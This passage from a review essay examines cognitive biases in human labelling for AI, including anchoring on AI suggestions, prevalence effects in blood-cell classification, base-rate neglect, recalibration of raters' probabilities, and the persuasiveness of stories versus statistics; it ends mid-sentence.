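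Draws and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing studies published at one conference between 2018 and 2020. Three team members judged which biases could have affected each task. They marked anchoring as possible in 22 studies (81%) and availability in 19 (70%), while only 8 of the 27 studies discussed any cognitive bias as an influence on their results. A bias counted as possible if the judges couldn't rule it out from the study's description, so these percentages don't measure how many labels the biases changed.

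### Checking an AI's suggestions

Many labelling projects now show raters a model's answer and ask them to correct it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact written these figures themselves, basing the wrong ones on real language model mistakes. Experts had already established the correct values.

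The experiment varied three things at random:

- whether participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one
- whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75

Beck and colleagues scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, so accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every figure 57%.

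Having to type in a correction made people reject fewer figures, both wrong and correct, and the two effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The requirement still matters for training data, because when a wrong figure gets through, the AI's mistake is recorded as approved by a human.

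The other two conditions made no real difference. People who had just seen three wrong suggestions in a row were no better at catching later ones, so early impressions of the AI didn't last. The bonus may have had little effect because it was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best. The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition in the instructions.

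Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The people who hadn't taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed much like the AI enthusiasts. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so some other trait linked to scepticism may explain the difference, but the pattern remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

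### Anchoring or automation bias?

A rater might accept a wrong figure of 533 tonnes because of either anchoring or automation bias. In anchoring, the rater considers that number first and doesn't move far enough from it, whoever supplied it. Automation bias depends on the source: the rater trusts software to get such things right and would have checked the same number more carefully if it had come from a colleague.

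Beck and colleagues couldn't separate anchoring from automation bias, because every participant saw suggestions, all attributed to an AI. The link with participants' attitudes toward AI suggests automation bias. The effect of having to type a correction suggests that participants also accepted suggestions to save effort.

To tell them apart, researchers need one group that sees no suggestion and another that sees the same suggestion without the AI's name on it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) included both groups in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They hired 410 workers in total. In the main part of the experiment, workers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, choosing from 20 tags such as mistrust or advice from family. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

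Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the tags that GPT-4 had assigned to the same quotes. When they could see GPT-4's tags, they chose between 81% and 87% of them across three displays. One display labelled the tags "Suggested tags", another labelled them "Suggested tags from AI", and a third highlighted them in advance. The three results were within six points, so naming the AI can't have made much difference. That favours anchoring over automation bias, although workers may well have guessed where unattributed tags came from.

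Haste is unlikely to explain the result this time. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each quote, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 for those who saw none, though part of that time went to an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident.

It is harder to say how much of the shift was error. With 20 tags to keep in mind, people can miss one that fits, and a suggestion can remind them of it. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' characteristics from what they say, found cases of this. In one, human labellers overlooked an Italian speaker's remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian, while a language model correctly flagged it as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. But some of the changes that Schroeder and colleagues recorded are too large to ignore. People applied the tag for basing vaccine decisions on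 data to 4 quotes when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions, a difference that would change the conclusions of a study on why New Yorkers got vaccinated.

Suggestions are a particular problem because everyone sees the same one, so a wrong tag can become a shared error that a majority vote doesn't remove. Agreement then stops being a useful sign of quality, because it can rise without the labels getting better. All five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when they worked alone and 38% when the tags were highlighted in advance. The *WhoSaidIt* team revealed the model's answer only after the rater had given their own. This is a sensible precaution, but the team based it on earlier research and didn't test it.

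### What came before

Even without suggestions, raters can be influenced by the items they have just seen. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports an experiment in which 240 workers rated five items, with two workers assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, and the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers kept their early scores close together, probably to leave room for something better or worse. This is reasonable when they haven't seen the remaining items, but it means that an item's score depends on when it appears.

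Neighbouring items can also affect each other's labels by contrast. One annotator scoring Estonian texts for subjectivity noticed that a run of very subjective texts made the next one seem more objective. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives this as a possible reason why annotators disagreed, but it is one person's impression and the project didn't test it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a statistical model that could be used to test it. The model has a parameter, ρ, for each rater, which links the quality of the previous case to how strictly the rater scores the current one. A positive ρ means that a good case makes the rater harsher on the next. The paper calls this "anchoring", although the score moves away from the previous case instead of towards it.

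Measured contrast effects are sometimes small. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), people scored several machine translations of the same text on one screen, which is about as close as these experiments get to judging a preference pair. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen, which is less than the usual gap between translation systems. Its position on the screen made very little difference.

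The order of the questions can affect labels more than the order of the items. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The participants labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Some of the advice has no experiment behind it. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) warn that raters who receive information in stages may give some of it too much weight because of when it arrived, and they recommend rotating texts among raters. Their paper is a review and reports no measurements of its own.

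Shuffling the order is still good advice, because it turns a contrast effect from a shared error into random noise. The Estonian annotators each saw the texts in a different random order, so any contrast effect would have affected different texts for different people. Projects also need to save the order each rater saw. Beck and colleagues shuffled their tables, but their software didn't record the resulting order, so they couldn't check for order effects.

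## How do raters handle base rates?

Shuffling deals with the order of the items, but raters also respond to the overall mix, which is called the prevalence effect. When few of the cells in a set of blood images are cancerous, raters become reluctant to call any cell cancerous and miss more of the real cases. When most are cancerous, they raise more false alarms.

Someone who answers "99%" to the disease-test question shows base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how rare the disease is. By contrast, a rater who labels a cancerous cell healthy because nearly all the others were healthy has given rarity a lot of weight, perhaps too much. Reminding raters that positives are rare should therefore help with the disease question, but it would probably make them miss more cancerous cells.

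Researchers have measured the prevalence effect in people who label images for real projects, while the evidence on base-rate neglect comes mostly from word problems.

### Missing rare cells

The most thorough work on raters uses images of white blood cells, some of which are "blasts", abnormal cells that often indicate leukaemia. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) began by reanalysing two experiments on university students. In one, 39 students classified cells in blocks where 25%, 50% or 75% were blasts. In the other, 57 students saw some blocks with 50% blasts and then many with either 10% or 90%. The researchers told the students the percentage before each block and gave feedback only during practice.

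Misses fell and false alarms rose as blasts became more common. At 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blasts.

To test whether voting would help, the researchers drew seven judgements at random for each image, took the majority, and repeated this 100 times. Voting reduced misses and false alarms in most conditions, although misses still rose as blasts became rarer. But the majority missed more blasts than the average student when only 10% of images showed blasts, and raised more false alarms when 90% did. In both cases, adding votes increased the error further.

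A student who misses 51.1% of blasts gets 48.9% of them right. If three such students judge a blast independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 = 0.117 + 0.367 = 0.484

A majority vote of three raters is right 48.4% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right about 47.6% of the time. A project that pays for seven labels therefore gets a slightly less accurate result than it would have got from one.

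This calculation assumes that all blasts are equally hard to recognise. Suppose instead that 90% of students recognise half of the blasts and 8% recognise the other half. The average is still 49%, but a majority vote of seven students finds nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, so it finds about 50% overall. A project therefore can't predict from the average miss rate alone whether voting will increase misses.

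### How raters find out what is rare

Raters on a labelling project often aren't told the base rate and have to work it out, and feedback seems to be how they do it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, without telling them how common blasts were. Partway through, the share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to say "blast" when they got feedback after every image, but neither changed significantly without it. The professionals were more accurate (80% against 68%) and shifted less.

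A rater who keeps answering "no" and being told this is correct learns that positives are rare. Without feedback, a run of "no" answers could also mean that the rater is missing positives.

The pattern extends beyond blood cells. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, which includes looking for weapons in luggage and tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people were less willing to say "yes", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from everything else. Feedback after each item increased the shift by about one standard deviation. The 1.8 estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the eligible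 comparisons lacked usable data.

The base rate in one task can also affect how raters label the next. For *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected over 300,000 judgements of skin lesions from 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users who had just labelled 80 images with few melanomas, with feedback, were less willing to say "melanoma" in their next set, however many melanomas it contained, while those who had just finished a set with 50% melanomas were more willing. The time between the two sets, which ranged from almost nothing to several days, made no significant difference. When a company moves raters to a new project, the base rate in their old project may therefore still affect their labels.

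When a category has unclear boundaries and nobody gives feedback, people can instead apply it more broadly as clear examples become rare. Lyu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people began to call more purplish dots "blue" as blue dots became rare, and judged more borderline research proposals unethical as clearly unethical ones became rare. Neither Lyu and colleagues nor Wolfe found a significant effect of this kind in medical images, where there is a right answer to learn. But judging whether a chatbot's answer is rude or harmful is more like judging whether a proposal is unethical than like identifying a melanoma. Raters who check answers for rudeness without feedback might start flagging milder remarks as the chatbot improves, which would hide the improvement.

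### Is it a mistake to say "no" more often?

To be right as often as possible, a rater should say "no" more often when positives are rare. Signal detection theory, which Locke and Robinson (2021) explain in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, shows how much more often.

In this model, each image gives the rater an impression of how cancerous the cell looks, expressed as a number. The numbers for healthy cells form a bell curve. The numbers for cancerous cells form another, with the same spread (hence "equal-variance") but a higher average. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the rater's sensitivity, d′. The rater says "cancerous" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off called the criterion, c, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, then:

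- miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)
- most accurate criterion = ln(number of healthy cells / number of cancerous cells) / d′

If half the cells are cancerous, a rater with d′ = 1.5 is most accurate with a criterion of 0, and misses 23% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flags 23% of the healthy ones. If 10% are cancerous, the most accurate criterion rises to ln(9)/1.5, or about 1.46, and the rater misses 76% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flags only about 1% of the healthy ones. The rater then labels 91% of cells correctly, which is the highest accuracy possible with that d′ but hardly better than the 90% from answering "healthy" every time.

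Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does k times as much harm, the best criterion at a 10% base rate becomes ln(9/k)/d′.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Cancerous cells missed | Healthy cells flagged | Mistakes per 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 76% | 1% | 88 |
| 9 times as much | 23% | 23% | 227 |
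| 20 times as much | 10% | 41% | 382 |

So the shift towards "no" isn't irrational in itself. It does harm when misses matter more to the people running the project than to the raters, or when the raters' pay gives them too little reason to avoid misses.

The students may even have shifted too little. They missed 51.1% of blasts at 10% prevalence. A person maximising accuracy would need a d′ of about 2.1 to miss that few, which means getting about 85% right on an even mix of blasts and non-blasts. Lyu and colleagues' novices averaged 68%. Unless the students were far better than that, they said "blast" more often than accuracy alone would justify. They may have wanted to avoid missing a cancer, or they may have given the base rate too little weight.

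Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, found the same thing in a task unrelated to cancer. They asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots, and on some trials told them that one side was three times as likely as the other. People moved their criterion towards the more likely side, but only about 70% to 80% as far as the stated odds justified. The favoured side was actually right on 66% of those trials instead of the promised 75%, and by that standard people moved too far. But they got no feedback and couldn't have known this, so the stated odds are the fairer test. On that test, a rater can show both effects in one judgement, leaning towards "no" because positives are rare, but not by as much as their rarity warrants.

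### The base rate, counted nine times

The criterion that works best for one rater can work badly for a group that votes. For example, nine independent raters, each with d′ = 1.5, might vote on a set of cells of which 10% are cancerous. If each uses the criterion that is most accurate for a person working alone, the majority misses about 96% of the cancerous cells and makes 96 mistakes per 1,000 cells, compared with 88 for a single rater. If each instead judges as though half the cells were cancerous, the majority makes about 33 mistakes per 1,000.

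The second group does better because a vote should pool what the raters saw. A rater who finds a cell slightly suspicious but answers "healthy" because cancer is rare leaves that suspicion out of the vote. When all nine do this, the vote counts the base rate nine times and leaves out all their suspicions. It would be better for raters to report the evidence and for the project to apply the base rate once, at the end. The actual gain would be smaller because real raters all look at the same ambiguous picture, so their judgments aren't independent.

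### Balancing the gold-standard items

Epping and colleagues tested a practical way to do something like this in a field experiment with 290 DiagnosUs users. A third of the images in each contest were gold-standard items, which came with feedback and determined who won the prizes. The rest were the images the project wanted labelled, and 20% of those were always blasts. The researchers randomly varied whether 20% or 50% of the gold-standard items were blasts, and whether users answered yes or no or gave a probability with a slider.

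When 20% of the gold-standard feedback items were blast cells, individual users missed about 35–40% of the blasts in the images they labelled and wrongly flagged about 10–15% of the healthy cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and wrongly flagged more healthy cells, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images to be labelled were the same in both cases, so the feedback items must have caused the difference.

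Only gold-standard items counted towards the prize, and users couldn't tell which images those were. Anyone who wanted to win had good reason to judge every cell as if it came from the gold-standard set, so it would be odd to call the users' behaviour in either group a bias. When 20% of that set were blasts, the contest rewarded users for saying "no" in doubtful cases, and they missed blasts, as you would expect with that reward.

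Balanced items can lead to many false alarms when positives are rare in the real work. If 1 item in 100 is positive, a single rater with d′ = 1.5 who judges as though the mix were even will find 8 of the 10 positives in 1,000 items, along with 224 false alarms. Those labels may be fine if a specialist checks every flagged item, but useless if they go straight into training. Epping and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of items, one for feedback with whatever mix produces the errors the project can best tolerate, and another for measuring quality, with the same mix as the real work.

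### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The sliders allowed for a second remedy. A rater who says "30%" has recorded a suspicion that a plain "no" would lose, and the project can later correct for the rater's habits by comparing their answers on gold-standard items with the truth. Epping and colleagues used a formula called linear-in-log-odds recalibration:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

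Here p is the probability the rater gave and q is the corrected one. (The researchers write α and β for a and b, but this β is not the rationality parameter.) The slope, a, corrects for confidence. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, an overconfident rater's 20% becomes 33% and their 80% becomes 67%, while a = 2 would change the same answers to 6% and 94%. The intercept, b, corrects a lean towards one answer. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, 20% becomes 58%, which suits a rater who habitually guesses too low.

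The researchers fitted the formula to each user separately. They then averaged nine users' corrected answers for each image and, in one version, fitted the formula a second time to those averages. The results when 20% of gold-standard items were blasts were:

| Type of label | Misses, individual users | Misses, nine users combined |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 35–40% | 28% |
| Probabilities as given | 35–40% | well below 28% |
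| Probabilities corrected for each user | 58% | about 55% |
| Corrected for each user, then for the group | – | about 9% |

Correcting each user greatly increased misses, while correcting the group greatly reduced them. The false alarm rate in the last row was about 3%, slightly higher than for the other combined labels but still low.

The 58% follows from doing the correction properly, even though it looks like a failure of the method. Someone who can barely tell the cells apart should answer close to 20% for every image, because that is how common blasts are. Nearly all of their corrected answers then fall below 50% and count as "no".

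Averaging doesn't solve this, because when several raters are each mildly suspicious, the combined estimate should be higher than any of theirs. Suppose three raters independently put the chance that a cell is a blast at 35%, when the base rate is 20%. Each has found evidence that roughly doubles the odds, from 1 to 4 up to about 1 to 2. Combining their evidence gives a chance of about 71%, but the average of their ratings is still 35%. In the experiment, cells with an average rating between 29% and 43% turned out to be blasts about 75% of the time. The second correction, which was fitted to the gold-standard items, moved those cells above 50%.

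A project that balances its gold-standard items and also recalibrates has to adjust b for the actual share of blasts. A formula fitted where half the cells are blasts will overestimate the probability of a blast where only a fifth are, unless the project subtracts ln 4 (about 1.39) from b. In the experiment, the group correction gave the best-calibrated labels under both mixes, but a bigger gap between the mixes would need a bigger adjustment.

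The precise figures warrant some caution. The 750 images for labelling came from only 300 different cells, because the researchers rotated each healthy cell to make four images. The error bars come from 100 random draws of the same users' answers, so they don't show how much results would differ with a new group of users. The study also used a single yes-or-no task, and Epping and colleagues say the effect may differ in other work such as content moderation.

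### Classifiers trained on the labels

The researchers then trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on held-out cells. The classifiers largely reproduced the pattern in their labels. Those trained on labels from the 20% feedback condition missed more blasts than those from the balanced condition, and within the 20% condition, those trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest. The classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels did slightly better than the labels, missing 24% of blasts compared with 28%. In every version, the classifiers' probabilities were less trustworthy than the labels', so correcting the labels doesn't ensure that the model's probabilities will be accurate.

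The same team had a different result when half of all the images were blasts. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive-inspired data engineering" to mean applying what psychologists know about judgement to how a project collects, weights and corrects its labels, without changing the model. They recalibrated each person's probabilities but not the group's.

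Their first experiment used 360 minimally trained workers from Mechanical Turk, who were badly overconfident. Cells they gave a 0% chance of being a blast were blasts 28% of the time, and cells they gave a 100% chance were blasts only 68% of the time. Recalibration left individual accuracy at about 65%, but raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 81.6% to 85.1%. The formula gives better judges more weight by moving a poor judge's answers towards 50%, where they barely affect the average, and leaving a good judge's answers further out. Six images with known answers per worker were enough to get most of the benefit.

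Among 175 DiagnosUs users, accuracy rose from 88.3% to 96.7%. Classifiers trained on their yes-or-no labels were 89.7% accurate on new images, while those trained on recalibrated labels were 96.0% accurate. Classifiers trained on Mechanical Turk workers' labels gained only about one percentage point from recalibration.

Individual recalibration helped here but raised misses to 58% in the other experiment, probably because the mix of cells was different. When half the cells are blasts, a poor judge's recalibrated answers gather around 50% and favor neither side, but when a fifth are blasts, they gather around 20% and count as votes for "healthy". A team that tests individual recalibration on a balanced pilot and then applies it to rare cases could therefore miss more of them than it expected.

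The DiagnosUs users in this experiment also erred in the other direction. A majority vote of about 62 people per image missed fewer than 2% of blasts but wrongly flagged 22% of healthy cells. Epping and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the users whose occupation they knew worked in medicine or were training for it, and people in medicine learn to fear a missed cancer more than a false alarm. Averaging the probabilities that users gave with sliders wrongly flagged 23% of healthy cells, but recalibrating those probabilities cut the figure to 6%. Raters may therefore share a bias because of their training as well as the mix of items, and majority voting did not remove it here.

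### Does feedback cure base-rate neglect?

Gold-standard feedback clearly teaches raters how common something is, but it only slowly teaches them to use a base rate that appears as a number in a question. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, gave 64 students a problem with the same structure as the disease test. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test gives the right result 80% of the time. The students had to estimate how likely a project is to be a success if its test is positive. The correct answer is 41%. Over half of the students ignored the base rate and answered 80%, and fewer than 5% were right.

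The students then repeated the task for 200 rounds, each time learning the test result and whether the project had succeeded, with all earlier results on the screen. Their average answer fell from 64% to 54%. Another 64 students did the same task without being told the 15% or the 80%, so they could learn only from the results. They ended at about 46%, closer to the correct answer than the first group, who had enough information to calculate it.

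Esponda and colleagues attributed the gap about equally to misplaced confidence and inattention. Students who were told after the first round that their answer was wrong gave an average answer of 42% after 200 rounds, which was almost exactly right. The evidence for inattention came from a version where students could lock in their answer and stop looking at results. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. A running table of how often a positive test had meant a success also brought the average down to 44% among students who knew the numbers.

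Some of the learning carried over when the researchers changed the base rate and the accuracy of the test. Students who had known the numbers all along now did better than the others, many of whom neglected the base rate as soon as they were given the numbers. Withholding the numbers had helped those students answer the earlier problem but had not taught them how to solve a new one.

This suggests that marking gold-standard items one at a time isn't enough to train raters. Telling them plainly that their method is wrong and showing them a tally of outcomes would probably work better. But the participants in the experiment were students judging imaginary projects, not choosing between two pieces of writing.

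People badly underuse the base rate in the projects problem but respond to it readily when they classify cells. A likely reason is that an image comes with no competing number. In the projects problem, the 80% looks like an answer, which fits Bordalo and colleagues' finding that people seize on whichever figure stands out. A cell gives only a vague impression, so "10% of these are blasts" may be the most definite information a rater has. Whether people were told the base rate or learned it from experience can't fully explain the difference, because the students in the first blood-cell study also received it as a percentage.

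### Base rates in AI answers

No published study appears to have measured base-rate neglect in raters choosing between AI answers. In the closest work, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) examines how an AI system's uneven training data and its users' neglect of base rates might combine to affect how far people should trust the system. Deciding whether to accept one AI recommendation is a different task from comparing two answers for a reward model. Until someone tests working raters with something like the 2%-or-69% preference pair, the claim that they neglect base rates rests on evidence from other people doing other tasks.

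Raters seem most likely to neglect base rates, if they do so at all, when judging written answers, because that task is more like the projects problem than the blood cell task. A chatbot's answer usually includes a prominent figure, such as the accuracy of a test, but often leaves out the base rate.

The prevalence effect is harder to apply to preference pairs. If the order is random, the better answer is equally likely to be on either side of the screen, so raters have no reason to become reluctant to choose one side. But the effect could easily influence raters who check single answers for factual errors or dangerous advice, since these problems become rarer as models improve. With d′ = 1.5, a rater who only tries to maximize accuracy would miss 76% of errors when one answer in ten contains one, and 99% when one in a hundred does. Real raters would probably shift less than that. Still,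 a fall in the number of flagged errors could mean that the model has improved, that raters have stopped noticing errors, or both, and researchers would need gold-standard items with known errors to tell which.

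## Do raters favour sensational content over statistics?

Suppose a user is about to start a new drug, mentions that 3 of the 6,000 patients in its trial had a severe allergic reaction, and asks how worried to be. One chatbot answer gives the risk as 1 in 2,000, and another opens with a woman whose throat swelled shut on the bus home from the pharmacy. A rater who picks the second answer because of her story has favoured sensational content over a statistic.

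The availability heuristic suggests that raters would favour sensational content. Vivid cases come to mind easily, which makes a danger seem more common or an answer more convincing, so raters would choose answers that feature such cases. Psychologists have studied these effects on memory and judgement for almost fifty years, but the results are weaker than the fame of the idea suggests. Nobody appears to have tested whether the effects extend to raters' choices by asking them to choose between a vivid answer and a statistical one.

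"Vivid" has a fairly settled meaning in this research. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) takes its definition from the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, who call information vivid when it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to picture, and close to the reader in time, place or sensory experience. Sensational content is vivid content that is also dramatic or alarming, so a good description of a soup can be vivid without being sensational.

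### Do dramatic deaths seem more common than they are?

In 1978 the psychologists Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They fitted a line showing the typical estimate for a cause of a given frequency. Estimates for botulism, tornadoes, floods and homicide were above the line, while those for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it. A local newspaper's coverage was skewed in the same direction. It reported homicide 9.6 times as often as suicide, although homicide was 23% less frequent. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people overestimate sensational causes of death, and suggested news coverage as a reason. The study became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic.

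They reached that conclusion by inspecting the results, without testing statistically whether dramatic and undramatic causes differed. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) ran that test and looked for studies that had repeated the original.

Pachur used the original researchers' descriptions to sort the causes of death into 22 dramatic ones, 17 undramatic ones and 2 that fitted neither group. As a check, 250 people rated how dramatic they found each cause, and their ratings largely agreed with the sorting. Pachur then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by people's estimates and by media coverage, and put each ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. A cause that is 10th from the bottom of the 41 by actual deaths but 20th by people's estimates rises from 0.225 to 0.475, a distortion of 0.25. Pachur asked whether dramatic causes have larger upward distortions than undramatic ones that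 are about as common.

Two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, measured both estimates and media coverage. The table gives each dataset's Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if drama makes a difference than if it doesn't. Values below 1 are evidence against a difference.

| Study | People | Bayes factor, media coverage | Bayes factor, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
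| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three together | 204 | 2,430 | 0.14 |

The 1978 claim holds up in a proper test on the 1978 data but not on the other two datasets. The media do overplay dramatic deaths. In a list of 41 causes of death, a dramatic cause ranked about ten places higher in media coverage than an equally common undramatic one, but only about one place higher in people's estimates.

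Pachur's abstract goes further, reporting evidence "for the absence" of a difference across all the datasets. That holds for the three in the table, but another eight datasets recorded only people's estimates. With all eleven included, the Bayes factor is 0.40, or 0.67 using the drama ratings, both inconclusive on Pachur's own scale. The ratings even show a small effect in the expected direction, with a 95% interval that just excludes zero. Pachur also co-wrote both the German and the Swiss study, so they aren't independent checks. Any effect is probably small and may be zero.

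Ranks also don't show errors in the size of an estimate. Someone who guesses ten times too many tornado deaths still counts as accurate if they put tornadoes in the right place on the list. A user deciding whether to take a drug needs to know the size of the risk as well as its rank.

These findings are consistent with the availability heuristic. In the three main datasets, people's estimates followed the number of deaths they could recall among family, friends and acquaintances (a Bayes factor of 120), but not the amount of media coverage (0.17). Pachur suggests that people judge by the examples that come to mind, but discount examples from sources they consider unrepresentative. It's unclear how raters would treat the woman on the bus, who is neither an acquaintance nor a news item, but they might well discount her too.

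### Do stories persuade more than statistics?

Raters could still favour the story because they find it more convincing, even if it doesn't make the reaction seem more common. Many experiments have tested whether stories are more convincing than statistics, but the meta-analyses that pool them disagree.

Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics persuade more depends on emotional engagement. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, the issue concerned health, or the reader was personally affected. Statistics had more influence when the threat was mild, the issue wasn't about health, or it affected someone else. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis aimed at health campaigns, found that statistics had more effect on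 beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that stories in environmental messages raised both people's sense of risk and their intention to act, and that the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on conditions such as whether the figures were local.

Freling and colleagues' findings suggest that the drug question should affect users and raters differently. The user faces a severe threat to their own health, so the story should persuade them more than the statistics. For the rater, the threat is to a stranger and may not be very engaging after forty similar prompts, which favours the statistics. The 2015 meta-analysis also suggests that statistics should influence the rater more, since choosing the better answer has more to do with belief and attitude than with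 any plan to act. Both are inferences from persuasion research, in which participants rarely compare two messages side by side.

Stories can persuade people. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that match it. But this doesn't show that stories persuade more than statistics, because a statistic might have shifted those beliefs just as much.

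Blondé and Girandola pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 people to test the broader question of whether vivid messages persuade more than plain ones. Vivid messages had an advantage of 0.31 standard deviations for attitudes and 0.39 for intentions. The attitude gap means that a random person who saw the vivid version would have a more favourable attitude than a random person who saw the plain one about 59% of the time. The true advantage may be smaller, because Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the averages. Many of the experiments also compared photographs with text or diagrams, so they are weak evidence about anecdotes in a chatbot's answer.

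Their review describes a pair of experiments that matter more for raters than the averages do. Vividness raised people's ratings of how persuasive a message was, but didn't change their attitudes. Preference pairs collect the first kind of judgement, so a rater could favour the woman on the bus because the example seems persuasive, even if it doesn't change the rater's own view.

### How long a story lasts

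Timing also changes the result. In *Stories, statistics, and memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) told 984 people about imaginary products. People then saw a statistic summarising many reviews, a story containing one review with some detail, or nothing. They guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive, once straight away and again a day later. The table shows how far their guesses moved from 50% in the direction of the information.

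| Information | Straight away | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20 points | 5 points |
| Story | 18 points | 12 points |

The published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that the effect on people's beliefs faded by 73% over a day for statistics and 32% for stories. Graeber and colleagues attribute this difference to competition between memories. Statistics are easier to confuse with one another because they lack a story's distinctive details. Consistent with this explanation, further experiments found that the gap grew when people had to keep track of more products. It shrank when the statistic came with some context, and stories lost their advantage when people read many similar ones.

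People's mistake was to forget the statistic, but it can be rational for one review to move them almost as far as a summary of many. If every share of positive reviews is equally likely to begin with, a single positive review should raise the guess from 50% to about 67%, a move of 17 points. People who read a story moved 18 points.

Raters usually choose within minutes of reading, so the relevant column is "straight away", where the statistic was slightly ahead. Memory matters more for what raters read before the task. Someone who read about a drug scandal last week will remember the victim better than the rate, and may find an answer that mentions such victims more plausible. A long run of similar anecdotes in the rating queue should have less effect, if the result about competing stories applies here.

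Another experiment removes the memory delay, which makes the task more like rating. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, either alone or with a story, which was a paragraph praising or criticising the company's leadership. In the key condition, people then learned that the verdict was about a different company, so their estimate should have returned to 50%. It stayed 1.3 percentage points off when the verdict had come alone and 4.2 points off when it had come with a story. The story still had an effect when people knew before reading it that it was irrelevant.

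People were also more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant bare verdict. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them, so asking raters whether an anecdote swayed them would miss part of the problem.

Musolff and colleagues call the bare verdict a "statistic", but it is one analyst's opinion, so the experiment doesn't compare a story with a summary of many cases. They also conclude that the effect disappears when the story is neutral in tone. The extra effect of a written story did fall from 2.4 points to 0.9, but with 750 people in each group, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

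### What raters have rewarded

Among raters themselves, the nearest evidence concerns other features of style. The closest parallel comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, who studied assertive wording. They told language models to answer either in a cautious, uncertain way or authoritatively and persuasively, and recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The raters didn't see the instruction about tone. They marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and their own instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a subset themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the results were:

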